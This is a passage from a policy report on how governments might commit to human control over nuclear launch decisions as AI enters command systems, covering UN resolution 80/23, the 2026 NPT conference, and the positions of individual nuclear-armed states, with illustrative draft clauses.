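The rates do not carry over to nuclear officers. The cadets were students classifying pictures for a little course credit. Officers on a warning shift are specialists who work in teams, follow drilled procedures and have more than ten seconds. In other respects the officers' position is worse. The cadets could find the right answer in the picture, but an officer facing an alarm may have nothing so conclusive to check. A warning system is also right almost every day, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently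 accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment also did not test the opposite failure, in which people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

Selected and trained people sometimes accept a machine's mistake even when they have the means to detect it, and that finding probably does carry over. A promise that a human will approve the launch does not prevent this. Overruling the machine is not always safer, either. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A good clause would therefore have to give people a way to check the machine as well as the right to ignore it.

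### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Vague wording would matter less if all governments understood it in the same way. Saltini's study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, is the main attempt to find out whether they do. The study drew on confidential meetings with experts and on reviews the network had commissioned of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing.

All five NPT nuclear-weapon states appeared to reject complete automation of nuclear decisions, but they differed on what keeping humans in the loop involves. American sources were explicit that a person should make the final decision, and British and French sources stressed human intervention. Chinese scholars and some officers expected AI to stay in a supporting role, though no official text applied this to nuclear weapons. Russian sources valued human judgement but did not settle what kind or degree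 of control it required. There was little debate in any of the five states about AI in auxiliary systems. The statements Beijing and Moscow have published since the study do not define their terms, so the uncertainty remains.

Russia uses this vagueness as an argument against such terms. It objects that international law does not define "meaningful human control", and it complained in its reply to UN resolution 79/239 that such categories only politicise the discussion. In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) again rejected "reliability, explainability and traceability", calling such concepts subjective and non-legal. Both the reply and the 2026 paper are about military AI in general, not nuclear weapons.

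Russia argues instead that each state should choose its own forms of control, which need not be direct. The methods it accepts include making a system more reliable, limiting its targets and area of operation, testing it in real conditions, training its operators and being able to deactivate it in time. By that standard, a well-tested weapon could count as under human control even if no person is involved when it is used. If Russia applied the same standard to nuclear weapons, the promise in its 2026 NPT report would be much weaker than it sounds.

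The legal point is reasonable, and Western governments are also wary of the word "control". Su and colleagues note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that Britain expects human involvement to vary with the context. But Russia applies its objection unevenly. It rejects "reliability" as subjective, yet lists increased reliability first among its own methods of control. The "decisive human involvement" that Russia promises in its NPT report has no definition in international law either.

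According to Su and colleagues, officials from some non-nuclear states have privately raised a different objection, that focusing on human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Su and colleagues say these officials' doubts about the principle led to the removal of the nuclear clause from the 2023 Political Declaration. A drafter can meet this concern by adding one sentence.

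The best reply to Russia is to leave out the disputed phrase and state what must be true when a weapon is launched. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that regulators should judge conventional weapon systems by their behaviour rather than by labels such as "human-in-the-loop", partly because the same weapon can switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission.

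Existing documents could supply some of these conditions. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what operators should be able to do, including limit a system's targets, duration and area of use, change its mission and deactivate it. Russia's list contains several of the same items, so Russia could accept them without conceding the argument about terminology. For nuclear decisions, the European Leadership Network proposes that leaders at least know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

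Conditions take longer to negotiate than a single sentence and may reveal something about procedures, and a government can treat anything missing from the list as permitted. Some would also require a change of nuclear posture. A state that plans to launch before incoming missiles land cannot guarantee its leader ten minutes of deliberation if the missiles may arrive in eight. Rivals would need separate arrangements to check a condition, even one that the state itself can test in an exercise.

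### An illustrative clause

The clause below is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It covers only a launch or an attack, and most of its detail is in the conditions. The first condition would prohibit an automatic Dead Hand but allow a Perimeter in which a surviving officer gives the order. The second adapts the European Leadership Network's minimum. The third extends the American two-source rule to AI, and a state without both satellites and radars could meet it by waiting for confirmed detonations, as Soviet procedure normally required. The fourth is probably the hardest to accept, because a state that relies on launch on warning would have to forgo such a launch if its leader had not decided in time.

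> The Government will not launch a nuclear weapon, or allow an uncrewed vehicle to attack with one, unless all of these conditions hold:
>
> 1. An authorised person has ordered that particular launch or attack, after the event that prompted it. Activating an automatic system in advance does not count as an order.
> 2. That person knows which warnings, summaries and options an AI system produced and how well it performed in testing, and can question people who have examined the underlying evidence.
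> 3. If the order responds to a reported attack, two sources that use different physical principles have confirmed the attack, and people assessed each source before any AI system combined them. Confirmed nuclear detonations on the state's territory also meet this condition.
> 4. Everyone whose consent the procedure requires can refuse. If no authorised person gives the order in time, no launch or attack follows.
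>
> This commitment does not endorse the use of nuclear weapons.

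## Choosing the form and the forum

A government that has settled the wording of its declaration can publish it alone, exchange it for a rival's statement, sign it with the other P5 states, seek a vote at the United Nations or negotiate a treaty. These forms differ in which states must consent to them, and some are much easier to abandon than others.

| Form | Who must agree | What binds the state | How it can lapse | What speaks for it |
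|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral statement | One government | Its own policy, and law only if it clearly meant to bind itself | A later government replaces it or stops repeating it | It is quick, and the government can fit it to its own system |
| Parallel statements | Each government separately | The same, plus the risk that others will drop their promises too | One withdrawal gives the others a reason to follow | Rivals need not sign anything together, and states outside the NPT can take part |
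| Joint P5 statement | All five governments | A political commitment to a single text | One of the five disowns it, or relations worsen until nobody invokes it | There is only one wording to interpret |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting for or against | Nothing, on a subject like this one | States stop renewing it, or support falls | All nine nuclear-armed states can vote on the same text |
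| Treaty | Every state that joins | International law | It expires, or a party withdraws, normally after giving notice | It outlasts a change of government and can provide for inspections |

### What "not legally binding" means

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong. The injured state can demand that it stop and repair the harm, can take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, and can sometimes sue in the International Court of Justice. Breaking a political commitment has none of these consequences. Other governments can respond only with steps that were lawful anyway, such as cancelling talks or withdrawing a matching promise.

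A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers were an international agreement between Qatar and Bahrain. A state can also bind itself unilaterally. In 1974 the court held that France had taken on a legal obligation when its president and ministers publicly announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, although no other state had accepted the promise. The judges looked for an intention to be bound and said courts should narrowly interpret any statement that limits a state's freedom of action.

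By that test, the existing declarations on human control are probably not binding. Most describe a policy, often a long-standing one, and none clearly signals an intention to create a legal obligation. A drafter can remove the doubt by adding one sentence that says whether the declaration is meant to be legally binding.

The General Assembly can only make recommendations on matters like this one, even when it uses the word "demands". Its resolutions can still help to form customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and what they believe the law requires of them. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a long series of Assembly resolutions had not established a ban on using the weapons, partly because so many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. A nuclear-armed state that votes against a resolution is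 therefore also protecting its legal position.

Breaking a political commitment can still have consequences. Allies may object, and the rival may stop keeping its own promise. In late October 2025 President Trump told the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing immediately, which put in doubt a voluntary moratorium that the United States had kept since 1992. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that Russia said it would test if the United States did. Such reactions depend on other states being able to see the breach. Seismic stations can detect a test explosion, but nothing comparable would reveal that a government had let software take over a step in its launch procedure. Unless someone leaked the change, the government might face no political consequences.

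Treaties make leaving harder but don't prevent it. Bjertén and Varella note that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all begun to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and that Ukraine had declared its obligations "suspended". The five states still had to announce their exit and explain it to the other parties.

### Statements by one government or several

Most nuclear-armed states have chosen to make unilateral statements, whose weakness is that a state can quietly drop them. Explaining its votes at the UN in November 2025, India described moratoria on producing material for warheads as "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). A unilateral promise of human control has the same three defects.

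Parallel statements reduce the first two a little, because each government knows that if it drops its promise, the other side may do the same. They also let rivals agree without appearing together. But each government tends to use its own words, as the record since 2022 shows, so nobody can be sure that the promises match.

A joint statement by the P5 would give five of the nine nuclear-armed states a common wording. The five have held regular talks, known as the P5 process, since 2009. In January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, their leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five issued no joint statement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, although each had by then made some promise of human control.

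The politics around a joint statement are probably a bigger obstacle than its content. In October 2025 France, Britain and the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that one nuclear-weapon state, evidently China, was building up its arsenal in secret and that another, evidently Russia, was using nuclear threats in a war of aggression. A joint statement would require all five nuclear-weapon states to present themselves as responsible nuclear powers while some of them deny that the others are.

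### Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the subject to the General Assembly in 2025. The result was the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. In its four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that contains its decisions, the Assembly

- demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist;
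- urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this principle and put it into practice, and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without harm to their security, how they carry out these policies;
- stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
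- places the subject on the agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

The demand covers the whole of NC3, the widest of the four objects a drafter can choose. The Assembly did not define "control and oversight", so it is unclear whether an automatic sensor with a supervising officer would comply. The second paragraph covers fewer states than it seems to, because in UN usage "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the NPT recognises. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would then be covered only by the general demand.

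The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained.

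In committee, states also voted separately on two paragraphs. One, in the preamble, contains a warning that AI can malfunction, be hacked or "produce hallucinations", with catastrophic results. The other puts the subject on the 2026 agenda. The table shows these votes, taken from the United Nations record of the committee's proceedings, and the reasons each government gave.

| State | Paragraph on AI's flaws | Paragraph on the 2026 agenda | Whole resolution | Reason given |
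|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No | Too little on AI's benefits |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | The same, in a joint statement |
| France | No | No | No | The same, in a joint statement |
| Russia | No | No | No | Premature, no agreed definitions, wrong forum |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Reportedly similar to the Western reason |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Concepts unclear, AI may help, technology should not carry a stigma |
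| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Reportedly, risks outside NC3 missing and national differences ignored |
| Israel | No | No | No | None in its statement before the vote |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No | None in its statement before the vote |

### The reasons governments gave

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered on behalf of Britain and the United States, deals with the resolution in three sentences. The three governments objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeated their 2022 promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a nuclear decision.

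The complaint has some basis. The preamble mentions benefits of AI mainly for disarmament, such as better verification, and omits early warning and secure communications, where the nuclear-weapon states see most value in it. But the complaint does not explain a vote against. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, and Switzerland also wanted more balance, yet both voted in favour. Japan and India made the same point and abstained.

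Russia gave the fullest reasons. Its delegate argued that states should not separate nuclear AI from the wider subject of strategic stability, and that the discussion should take place mainly among nuclear-armed states. He also called the initiative premature because, without shared definitions of artificial intelligence or human control, any commitment would be "speculative", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). About six months later, Russia made a commitment in its own words in its NPT report, despite the lack of shared definitions.

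India abstained but stated that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This statement is plainly about use, whereas the one its foreign secretary made in Geneva three months later was vaguer. The quotation comes from an automatic transcript and should be checked against India's written statement before anyone relies on it.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, give a secondhand account of China's and Pakistan's reasons. They write that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan reportedly wanted the resolution to cover more risks, which fits its vote for the paragraph on AI's flaws.

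### Why oppose a text so close to one's own policy?

Part of the answer is that the Assembly's text differed more from these states' own declarations than it seemed to. The United States, Britain and France have promised human control of "critical" actions, and India has promised it for decisions, but the Assembly demanded it for entire command systems. It also asked the nuclear-weapon states to put the principle into practice and report on how they had done so, which goes well beyond affirming it.

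The separate votes suggest that the follow-up mattered too. France, Britain, the United States, Russia and Israel all voted against even putting the subject on the next year's agenda. The official record shows no separate vote on the demand for human control. The opponents did not single out that demand, but they may still have objected to it, since they could reject it by voting against the whole resolution.

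On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI in general by 167 to 5, and the votes on it help to separate the motives. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions, while Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation as saying that the broader text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Hostility to any UN role in governing AI may therefore explain much of the American vote, but the British and French votes must have had more to do with nuclear weapons.

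The most likely common motive is that these governments did not want states without nuclear weapons to set terms for their command systems. RSIS similarly argues that the opposition of four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states shows that even a non-binding text can create expectations they wish to avoid. None of the opponents stated this motive outright, though Russia came close.

Mexico had tried to make the text easy to accept, and told the committee that it created no new mechanism and cost nothing. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had given up a "considerable portion" of its ambition in the search for agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". No nuclear-armed state voted for the softened text, which suggests that these states objected to more than the wording.

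Zimbabwe supported the resolution but said that its vote was not a licence for any use of nuclear weapons. The resolution partly addresses that concern by demanding human control as a stopgap, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

The resolution may have had some effect despite the opposition. Within six months of the vote, India, Russia and the United States all issued statements on human control. But Russia and the United States made theirs in reports that the NPT review called for anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the Assembly influenced them. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

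Anyone citing the 2025 vote should check it against the record of the autumn 2026 session, because states' positions can change quickly. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed its successor a year later.

### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

NPT review conferences work by consensus, so any one of the 191 parties can block a final document. If the parties agree, the document carries political weight with all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but much less with India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan told the First Committee in 2025 that it was not bound by any conclusions of a review conference.

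The draft final document of the 2026 conference at first included language on AI and human control. ICAN France reported during the conference that negotiators had weakened this language, and they later removed it. The conference then failed to agree on a final document because of other disputes.

According to one account, Russia was the only state that opposed the AI language. That is plausible, given what Russia had said in New York the previous October, but it needs better evidence. Successive drafts show what changed but not who asked for it, and the United States, Britain and France had also voted against a text on the same subject. The account does not prove that the other four nuclear-weapon states would have accepted the language.

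The outcome also shows the risk of putting a promise into a large package. Even if the AI language had stayed in the draft, it would have failed with the rest of the document. Papers that governments submit in their own name do not depend on the conference reaching agreement. The 2022 review conference also ended without agreement, yet the working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to it became the most widely copied text on human control. The Russian and American reports of 2026 also still stand, even though that year's conference failed.

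### Summits on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain do not need consensus because each government decides whether to endorse the outcome. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, 60 of about 100 countries adopted a "blueprint for action" that repeated the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024). GZERO Media summarised the pledge as keeping nuclear weapons "solely in human control", which is stronger than a promise of human involvement in certain actions.

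Support was lower at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. Neither the United States nor China did. An opt-in text can keep firm language because nobody has a veto, but the states whose promises matter most can stay out. Most of the governments that endorsed the Seoul text have no nuclear weapons, so they had no nuclear practice of their own to change.

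### The treaty option

Support for a treaty comes mostly from people and states that do not control nuclear weapons. Nobel laureates and other experts called for one in the Rome Declaration of July 2026, which does not commit any government. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference in New York with an appeal to keep nuclear weapons under human control (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). The nuclear powers did not attend the conference.

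That treaty bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so a binding rule on AI added by its parties would not constrain any warheads. France, Britain and the United States also deny that the treaty contributes to customary law. The appeal still matters because states committed to abolition asked for human control in the meantime, despite the worry that doing so might make nuclear weapons look acceptable.

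The obvious place to negotiate a treaty with the nuclear-armed states is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, since all nine are members. But it works by consensus and has produced no treaty since the 1990s. France, Britain and the United States complain that for decades two states have blocked talks there on a ban on producing material for warheads.

Preparing the technical side in advance would also be difficult. In autumn 2025 Russia and the United States were the only states to vote against a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The United States objected to the cost. Russia argued that verification methods make sense only as part of a specific agreement, and warned that it would want to renegotiate from scratch anything the group produced without Russian experts.

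A more modest precedent is the text drafted in Mexico City nearly sixty years ago that Anduiza (2026) looks to in *Latin America's Long Game*. The text is evidently the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states have ratified a protocol to it in which they promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its parties. They accepted this legally binding promise in a treaty that other states had designed.

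A similar protocol could in principle contain a promise of human control. The United States told the First Committee that it prefers such regional protocols to a single global treaty, because it can weigh its relations with each region before it commits. But nuclear-weapon states often attach statements that narrow what they have accepted, and this can hold up agreement. The South-East Asian zone has existed since the 1990s, but France, Britain and the United States are still discussing with its members what statements they may attach to the protocol.

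A treaty among the nuclear-armed states is therefore unlikely soon, but parallel statements could include some of a treaty's useful features. Two rivals could publish identical texts on the same day and promise to give six months' notice before withdrawing. The existing declarations, most of them a single sentence, have no notice period, so a government can abandon its promise by not repeating it. A notice period would commit each government to announcing its withdrawal and give the other time to ask what had changed. If the two governments wanted to avoid a legal obligation, they would have to say so in the text, because a detailed exchange of promises with an exit clause could resemble a treaty.

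## Dealing with the states left out

A declaration gives one state an assurance about another. If China promises that a person will decide on any launch, that reassures the United States equally whether or not Israel has made the same promise. A state's absence matters more when a rival or neighbour has signed. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea therefore differ greatly in how much their absence matters.

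### Russia

Russia gave its own assurance in its 2026 NPT report but has not joined other states in a common promise of human control. The Arms Control Association describes Russia's approach to regulating military AI as generally unilateral, and the country's votes fit that description. In November 2024 Russia opposed a UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons for the second year running and voted against ten of its paragraphs, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

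Russia's stated reasons for objecting have shifted. In autumn 2025 it called a UN text on nuclear AI premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed the subject among themselves, according to the summary in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). At the NPT conference the following spring, it objected to a softer reference to human control as unnecessary, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The two objections don't fit together well, because calling the reference unnecessary suggests that the subject is settled, while the earlier objection was that it still needed discussion. Perhaps Russia thinks that its own doctrine settles the matter for itself, and that only nuclear powers should write any common text.

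Sethi and Samudra suspect that the nuclear-armed states are keeping human control as a bargaining chip. They infer this from the timing of the refusals, which is thin evidence, but their suspicion would explain why Russia insists on treating AI as part of strategic stability. In a wider negotiation, Moscow could trade a promise on AI for something it wants, such as limits on missile defence. There has been no such negotiation, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. If it happens, it would remove Russia's objection that the nuclear powers have not talked first.

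For Washington, a Western text without Russia leaves out the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Russia's unilateral assurance fills some of the gap, but Russia alone decides what the words mean, and it accepts indirect forms of control. American diplomats can now ask only what Russia meant by its own sentence. If both governments had signed the same sentence, the diplomats could ask whether the reserve crew of Perimeter, the backup system for launch orders, exercises the control it requires.

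### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are outside the P5 because the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear device before 1967. Both say they support human control, but both abstained on the UN resolution. India (2025) has published its explanation of that vote. The text confirms the automatic transcript's wording on human decisions, so a drafter can rely on that wording.

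In the same document, India asked that a proposed UN group on verifying disarmament answer to the Conference on Disarmament, consist of government experts and work by consensus. India would probably want similar terms for talks on AI, and the consensus rule would give Pakistan a veto too. Mennesson and Harjani report that Pakistan objected to the UN resolution partly because states differ in how they manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. Pakistan would therefore find it hard to accept a text that required states to publish their procedures.

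The short distance between India and Pakistan sets this pair apart. Islamabad and New Delhi are just under 700 kilometres apart. At such short range, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path flies for roughly √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The flight time is a little over six minutes for 700 kilometres, and about five for the 430 kilometres between Lahore and New Delhi. The formula leaves out the extra time while the motor burns, and a missile on a flatter path would arrive sooner. A US president facing an intercontinental attack might have several times as long before impact.

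Those six minutes have to cover detection, assessment, the decision and the order. A government can respond by letting software assess the warning or by giving officers in the field authority to fire. It can also wait until after impact and rely on weapons that would survive. On paper, India's policy of no first use favours waiting. Pakistan has smaller conventional forces, threatens to use nuclear weapons first against an invasion, and has built a short-range missile, the Nasr, for that purpose. It therefore has more reason to fear losing weapons near the front, and more to gain from keeping India unsure about who could fire them.

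A promise that a human will decide offers little reassurance when missiles can arrive within minutes, because a frightened human with two minutes to decide may do no better than a machine. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate, but its officers had only minutes to work out what was coming. Confidence that neither side launches on an unconfirmed warning would have helped them most, and that calls for a promise about launch posture more than about AI.

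A P5 text would also leave out India, China's neighbour, though for now this does Beijing little harm. ORF, an Indian research institute, sees little sign that New Delhi will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because politicians keep tight control of the weapons and the country's defence AI industry is young. This could change, since ORF's analysts also want India to upgrade its command system and warn against rigid doctrine after the wars in Ukraine and West Asia. China has long declined to hold nuclear talks with India, although the two ought to be the easiest pair to bind to a strict text. Both profess no first use, and neither policy requires a launch before enemy warheads land.

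### Israel

Under a policy known as opacity, Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its governments have repeated that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East, although outside experts estimate that it has about 90 warheads. An Israeli promise to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons would end the policy, because it would confirm that the weapons exist.

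The admission would end Israel's opacity, which makes it easier for Arab governments to resist pressure to build weapons of their own and spares Washington from openly defending an exception to its non-proliferation policy. Opacity also weakens a diplomatic campaign at the UN, where Egypt sponsors one resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and another, for the Arab states, on the risk of proliferation in the region. Switzerland complained that the second resolution "singles out one State", according to UN Transcripts. An Israeli declaration on AI would give the sponsors of both resolutions an official document to quote.

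Israel has no openly acknowledged nuclear rival in its region, so none of the other eight states is likely to make its own promise depend on an Israeli one. The lack of an Israeli declaration does more harm to neighbours without nuclear weapons, which would be the most likely targets of a mistaken launch. But they cannot infer from Israel's silence that it has automated any of its launch procedure, because it would be equally silent if humans controlled every step.

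### North Korea

North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state whose published law provides for an automatic nuclear strike. The law, which its parliament passed on 8 September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under an operation plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads the clause as an attempt to deter a "decapitation" strike, meant to kill the leadership before it can order retaliation. South Korea and the United States have rehearsed such strikes in joint exercises.

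The law's wording probably describes a standing order that people would carry out, though it sounds like a doomsday machine. The fullest argument for this reading is *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea. The analysts had already worked out five ways for Kim to make sure his weapons could be used without him. He could leave a recorded order, name a successor, let officers settle the details of a strike he had ordered, give them conditional authority in advance, or limit such authority to short-range weapons. They thought the law came closest to the recorded order, which commanders would receive if Kim feared that an attack was about to remove him. A recorded order would also suit Kim because he often replaces his generals and evidently does not trust them.

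The textual evidence cited for "humans in the loop" is a clause under which a command organisation, appointed by Kim, assists him "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". This evidence is limited because the clause is about helping a living leader and does not settle what happens once he is dead. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean professor Jun Bong-geun expects the organisation's role to be nominal anyway. A better reason to doubt that North Korea has an automatic launch system is that it would need sensors able to recognise an attack on the leadership and secure links that could fire scattered missiles without their crews. No public evidence shows that North Korea has either.

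Retellings tend to omit this detail. The introduction to *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) states that under the law the weapons launch automatically the moment command and control is endangered. In May 2026 Fox News described an automatic strike as part of an updated policy, but the sentence it quoted is nearly identical to the one from 2022.

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026, and the South Korean government released the text in May. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. Elsewhere the institute's analysis has "should" instead of "may", which would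 make delegation close to a duty. 38 North also reads the article as making delegation optional. North Korea itself published the full text on 10 November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*), so a drafter can now check the Korean.

Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it the first time that North Korea has mentioned delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that the article only publicises existing plans, and that the 2022 law already delegated authority. Yet the website's own 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim intended to pass launch authority to anyone. The older reading is closer to the wording of the automatic clause, which mentions a plan but names no successor. If that reading is right, Article 89 could slightly increase human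 control after Kim's death, because a surviving body with authority to fire can also decide not to. It would also mean that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

Neither a standing order nor delegation requires AI, so a text that prohibits only decisions by AI would not cover the arrangement. A promise that humans decide would not exclude it either, since Kim could truthfully say he had decided in advance. The illustrative clause would rule out the arrangement by requiring a new order after the triggering event.

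The gap is serious for South Korea and the United States. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) estimates that North Korea had 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and could make 7 to 18 more a year. Han also describes realistic drills of tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports and airbases. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for striking first if a nuclear attack is imminent, and for hitting North Korea's command system early. North Korea has ordered a nuclear strike if that system is in danger, so a false alarm on either side could set off both plans.

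A North Korean signature would not remove this danger by itself. Davenport notes that the parliament is largely symbolic and that its law is unlikely to restrain Kim if he wants something else. A declaration would bind him even less. The recent war with Iran has probably made the clause more attractive to him. Bennett says the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and that many senior Iranian figures died, though the structure of government survived. Kim could conclude that the United States is willing to try to kill an enemy's leadership and that arrangements for surviving such an attack are worth having.

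### Host countries and states without nuclear weapons

Some states without nuclear weapons would still take part in using them. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are generally believed to host American nuclear bombs. The United States keeps custody of the weapons and the codes, but in wartime some host countries' aircraft and crews would deliver the bombs. The American promise of human control covers carrying out the President's decision, but it is unclear whether this includes mission-planning software in a German or Dutch squadron. The hosts could remove the doubt by promising human control over their own part of the mission, without discussing American procedures.

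The number of states in this position is growing. Russia has placed nuclear weapons in Belarus, and France announced in 2026 that it would extend nuclear cooperation to eight European partners, according to Sethi and Samudra. In the NPT negotiations that spring, successive drafts weakened and then dropped the paragraph on nuclear sharing. A declaration on AI could cover shared weapons by applying to anyone who handles them, whichever country's forces they serve in.

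States with no part in any nuclear mission still have an interest because they could be targets or lie downwind of one. Some also depend on a nuclear power's promise to defend them, and ORF notes that they argue this protection becomes harder to judge when nobody can verify how much the command system relies on AI. Support at the NPT conference was therefore wide, with the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all backing some version of the language on human control. Switzerland had earlier criticised the UN resolution for neglecting what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and for leaving the follow-up vague. States without nuclear weapons have no launch procedure to reform, so pressing such questions is probably the most useful thing they can do.

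### Ways to bring them in

The P5 could issue a text that other states can join, but India is unlikely to sign one that begins with the NPT's division between recognised and unrecognised nuclear powers, which it has always rejected. The text would have to avoid the term "nuclear-weapon State" and be open to "any State". North Korea could then sign and present its signature as recognition. At the 2026 conference, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep a call for North Korean disarmament, while Russia said "this issue is closed". A clause stating that joining does not change any state's legal status would help. The Geneva Conventions contain such a clause for civil wars, so that a government can apply humanitarian rules to rebels without recognising them.

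Parallel statements would be easier to compare if a coordinator let each government keep its own wording but asked them all the same few questions: whether the promise covers warning and execution as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons, whether an order given before an attack counts as human control, and whether the promise extends to weapons stationed abroad. India and Pakistan could answer without accepting another country's definitions. A refusal would also be informative, except from Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

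Two regional rivals can adapt a promise to their geography. India and Pakistan could agree not to launch on a warning alone and to use their military hotline immediately after any accidental launch. They have exchanged lists of nuclear installations every January since 1992, even when relations were bad, so they have practice in keeping narrow agreements. But India also plans against China, so it may resist limits that apply only to its dealings with Pakistan. On the Korean peninsula, an agreement would have to include the United States, and North Korea would probably want assurances about decapitation strikes in return, which would make the negotiation much larger than one about AI.

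Israel could join only a text that asks the same of states with and without nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works this way. Israel signed it in 1996 without admitting anything, because every party makes the same promise not to conduct a nuclear explosion. An equivalent for human control might read as follows (the wording is illustrative):

> No State should allow a machine to decide to use a nuclear weapon. Each State that joins this text will apply that principle to everything under its jurisdiction or control. Joining does not imply that a State has nuclear weapons, and does not affect its status under any treaty.

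The formula would have to leave out detail, because Israel could not promise a second sensor or a named officer without confirming that it has nuclear weapons. Even general wording would not guarantee its consent, since it voted against a UN resolution whose central demand was also general. Many non-nuclear states would also need to sign, because if only the nine states believed to have nuclear weapons signed, Israel's signature would confirm that it has them.

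### Whether a partial declaration is worth having

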